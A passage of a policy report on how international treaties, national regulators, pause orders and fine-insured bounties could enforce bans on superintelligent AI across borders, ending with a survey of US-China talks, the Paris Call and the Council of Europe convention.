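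Scher acknowledged in June 2026 that the draft does not specify enforcement in detail. The informal estimate that criminalisation would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level therefore depends on laws that states have not yet written.

At the recent pace, the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, the same improvement would take 10 years with 10 percent of the effort remaining and 100 years with 1 percent. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could try the most promising ideas first. AI systems may also do much of the research by then, and the threat of prison deters only the people who run them.

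Two of the monitoring methods that Scher lists could help prosecutors. High-risk organisations might have to submit regular statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no banned research was under way or planned. Scher bases this on a 2002 American law that makes it a crime for company executives to certify false accounts. Lying to officials is a crime in many countries, so a false statement could support extradition where the research itself did not. Organisations might also have to register some research plans in advance, which would make it harder for a defendant to claim ignorance.

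A national parliament can also add prison terms without waiting for a treaty. The news site Forkast reports that a bill from the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison. If Congress passed it, American law would meet the sentence requirement for extradition. But the bill's definition includes systems that match human cognition across broad domains, while the MIRI draft defines ASI by its ability to destroy humanity. A country that had copied MIRI's wording might refuse to extradite someone for building a system only as capable as people.

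### Inspections within 24 hours

Under Article X, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approves, the host state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from a member state can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

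The searches would make it hard to remove a thousand chips, but staff could spend the day wiping the logs. Inspectors would then find an undeclared cluster, which is itself a violation, but they might be unable to show what anyone had trained on it.

The approval rule is a bigger weakness. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection on their own soil. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead proposes a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority can approve an inspection, so neither country could block one alone, though this might also make both less willing to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an even stronger rule, under which an inspection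 goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours.

Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto by letting the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to check compliance. The agreement's technical body must also give both countries everything it learns. Other members have no such guarantee, so a small state might have to rely on what those two countries chose to share.

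Even a successful inspection might not help a prosecutor much. Inspectors must protect the host's secrets and may pass only relevant information to the Council. The draft does not require anyone to send the logs to prosecutors in another country. If inspectors found the cluster in C, prosecutors in A would still have to make an ordinary request for legal assistance.

### Protection for whistleblowers

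Article X gives whistleblowers much stronger protection than existing asylum law. Members must not dismiss, prosecute or imprison people who report violations in good faith, and the same protection covers their relatives and close associates. Confidentiality agreements cannot stop whistleblowers from reporting. Members must offer them asylum and safe travel documents, and a member breaches the agreement if one of its officials reveals a whistleblower's identity without authorisation.

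An engineer on a secret Chinese project could therefore report it to the United States, and China would have promised not to punish the engineer. The same would apply to an American engineer who reported a secret project to China. Either government might still treat its engineer as a spy and could veto any finding against itself. The promise would be more useful to someone who had already left the country and wanted a permanent home.

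The draft does not include rewards. Scher and colleagues suggest states could add them, but recognise that other governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

### Disputes and the missing extradition clause

Suppose A believes B is protecting the researcher. Under Article XI, A can raise a formal concern, which B must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer does not settle the matter, A can take it to the Executive Council. The Council can require closer monitoring, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend action under Article XII, which allows force as a last resort.

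Belgium waited more than three years for a ruling against Senegal over Hissène Habré, so a five-day deadline would be much faster. But the Council has no deadline of its own, and the United States and China can each block a decision. The Council's listed powers also do not include ordering B to arrest, try or surrender anyone.

None of the draft's fifteen articles provides for extradition, and none obliges a state to prosecute a suspect whom it refuses to extradite. The omission fits the draft's main strategy of denying projects the chips they need. Article VII, for example, requires owners to switch off monitored chips if inspectors cannot verify how the chips are being used. If that system worked perfectly, a researcher who escaped arrest would not have the chips to train a large model.

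But chip controls do little to stop small experiments on better algorithms. Arresting the researcher could matter a great deal in such cases, and the draft gives other states no way to secure an arrest.

### National regulators in A Narrow Path

The plan in *A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the first, countries pass their own laws to prevent superintelligence. In the second, international institutions are meant to keep rivalry between states or a rogue project from undoing those laws. The third is for developing AI that people can control.

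Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. ControlAI wants such institutes to become independent regulators that license frontier developers and prohibit dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without permission. *A Narrow Path* would let regulators stop training runs, revoke licences permanently, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

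These powers would deter a domestic company far more than California's $1 million fine, but they work across a border only if the regulator there takes the same action. If A's regulator revokes the company's licence, the chips in C can keep running until C's regulator acts.

Critics doubt that every country's regulator would be independent enough to act. In China, the ruling party can overrule regulators, and local officials can gain investment and prestige by protecting a successful AI company. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Scientists traced much of the rise in CFC-11 to the same provinces. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors.

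China's civil nuclear regulators are not independent of the government either, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside them under treaty rules. An AI treaty could similarly rely on outside inspection instead of assuming that national agencies will resist political pressure. Officials in other countries might also hesitate to shut down their country's most valuable company.

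Companies might also deceive an honest regulator. A developer could train several models that each fall below the licensing limit, then merge them into a more capable one after the inspection. Licensing helps even less against a covert project that never applies for a licence.

*A Narrow Path* also calls for cloud providers and developers to be able to shut dangerous systems down. One reader commented that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for needless shutdowns. In the three-country example, the regulator would be C's, so A would still need C to act.

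### A pause ordered by safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow more development than the MIRI draft. Auditors would examine the models, information security and management of developers that exceed a set amount of training computation. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals set their lowest thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so states would have to agree on a threshold before their laws could match.

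*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* gives an example of an acceptable risk. A developer would have to show a regulator that the chance of losing control of its model was below 0.002 percent (one in 50,000) a year, a limit borrowed from nuclear reactors.

A prosecutor would have little hope of proving that an AI model's risk was 0.003 percent, because nobody can currently measure it that precisely. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

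A pause order would be a much better basis for a criminal offense. Prosecutors would only have to show that the developer knew of the order and kept training. Courts in A and B could apply the same test if both countries gave the network's orders legal force.

Governments might accept this treaty more readily than a ban because it leaves most AI work legal. But an order to pause comes only after the institutes have examined a model and found it dangerous, and a covert project would not submit its model for examination. The signatories would therefore need the same searches and informants as under a ban. They would also need a way to respond to a government that ignored an order to pause its own project.

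### How fine-insured bounties work

Hanson's scheme replaces much police work with private rewards. The law sets a large fine for a banned activity, and whoever proves that someone has done it collects the fine. Few people could afford the fine, so the law also requires people to buy insurance that covers it.

Insurers then have a reason to watch their customers. If an insurer thinks a company has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $50 million fine, it must charge at least $50,000 a year to cover the risk. If the company starts making chip purchases it cannot explain, and the insurer raises its estimate to 2 percent, the premium rises to $1 million, even before anyone can prove an offence.

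Extinction Bounties proposes enforcing AI rules in this way. Bounties have an advantage across borders, because a court can collect money without holding a suspect. Suppose the company in A carries out an illegal training run, and an engineer at the data centre in C has copies of the logs. The law in A sets a $50 million fine and gives the informant $10 million of it, the figures used in Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*. The engineer sees a 50 percent chance of winning the case and expects to lose $2 million in earnings and moving costs by reporting. In millions of dollars, reporting is worth

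0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

The engineer therefore has a good reason to report. The court does not need to extradite the researcher from B, because the company's insurer is in A and can pay.

### When the money is out of reach

Now suppose the company moves to a haven and drops its insurance. It keeps $1 million in A, $12 million in the United States, $18 million in other friendly countries and $100 million in the haven. The informant still receives a fifth of whatever the court collects. The asset figures are invented, and the table shows them in millions of dollars.

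| Who enforces the fine | Amount collected | Informant's share | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0.2 | −1.9 |
| The United States alone | 12 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| A coalition that includes both | 31 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Every country, including the haven | 50 | 10 | 3 |

Extinction Bounties proposes three routes for enforcing bounties abroad, which correspond to the last three rows. The best is a global treaty in which every country agrees on which activities to ban. The treaty would have to require members to collect one another's fines, because courts generally refuse to collect a foreign government's penalties unless a treaty requires it.

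If that proves impossible, a coalition could adopt matching laws. Extinction Bounties suggests the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia as members. China is not on the list, so a Chinese company with few foreign assets would have little to lose.

The third route is for one superpower to impose the fines on foreigners who do business with its citizens. In the example, American assets alone do not produce a large enough reward. The US government could add public money to the reward, which would persuade the engineer to report but would not increase the company's punishment.

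Extinction Bounties also predicts that international insurers will spread strict safety rules by demanding the same precautions from customers everywhere. This might work well for ordinary AI companies. A covert project would avoid insurers, so the law would have to ban chip sales to buyers without proof of insurance, and smugglers could still supply the project.

### Hush money, false accusations and sovereignty

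A company might pay an informant to keep quiet. In *The Catches*, a lab facing the $50 million fine offers $15 million to someone who would receive $10 million for reporting it. The lab saves money by paying off three people, but a fourth would raise the cost to $60 million. A lab with dozens of staff on a project would therefore struggle to buy everyone's silence, unless it valued the project's success at far more than the fine.

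Lawmakers could make bribery less attractive by giving the informant the whole fine, as in the basic version of Hanson's scheme. Nobody with a strong case would then accept less than $50 million to keep quiet. But an offender could arrange for a friend to claim the reward, and the two could share the insurer's money. To prevent this, lawmakers could let the insurer recover the money from the offender, or they could add a prison sentence, which would bring back the need for extradition.

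Large rewards might also attract false accusations. Extinction Bounties replies that informants are paid only if the accused is convicted, which discourages baseless claims.

England's experience shows the limits of that safeguard. From 1692 Parliament offered £40 for the conviction of a highway robber. In the 1750s a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel earned these rewards by staging robberies and giving false evidence. Joshua Kidden, an innocent man, was hanged in 1754 on the gang's testimony. A $10 million reward would be a much greater temptation, and an insider could know how to forge the computer files used as evidence. Courts would need independent evidence, such as the data centre's electricity records, and heavy penalties for anyone who fabricated a case.

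*The Catches* also notes that huge fines for poorly defined offences could frighten people away from useful research, including work on AI safety. Limiting the bounty to undeclared clusters and oversized training runs would reduce this problem, but it would also leave out the small experiments that are hardest to find by other methods.

Host states may object that another country is paying their citizens to spy. China complained about how campaigners gathered evidence on CFC-11, and C could prosecute the engineer for copying the logs. Extinction Bounties predicts that some governments would welcome the reduced risk, but the engineer could still be arrested in a country that did not. A coalition could offer informants asylum, as the MIRI draft does, but they would first have to leave the country.

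Bounties would be least effective against a government's own project, because a state does not need insurance and international law protects much of its property from foreign courts.

### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of an agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement creates an enforceable duty.

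Even so, the new channel resembles an early step in MIRI's plan. MIRI's *Summary* describes a path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next, the two governments set up secure communications and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could give investigators an early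 hint of a dangerous project, but a signatory that stayed silent would face no penalty.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Governments are not obliged to do so.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these initiatives that creates legal duties. States that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems have violated, and report to the other parties on what they have done. The convention leaves penalties to national law and has no court of its own, so governments are supposed to settle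 disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

The convention would be little help against a covert ASI project even if every host state ratified it. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a government could exempt its own secret project. The convention also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and a private group that never released its model could often rely on that exclusion.
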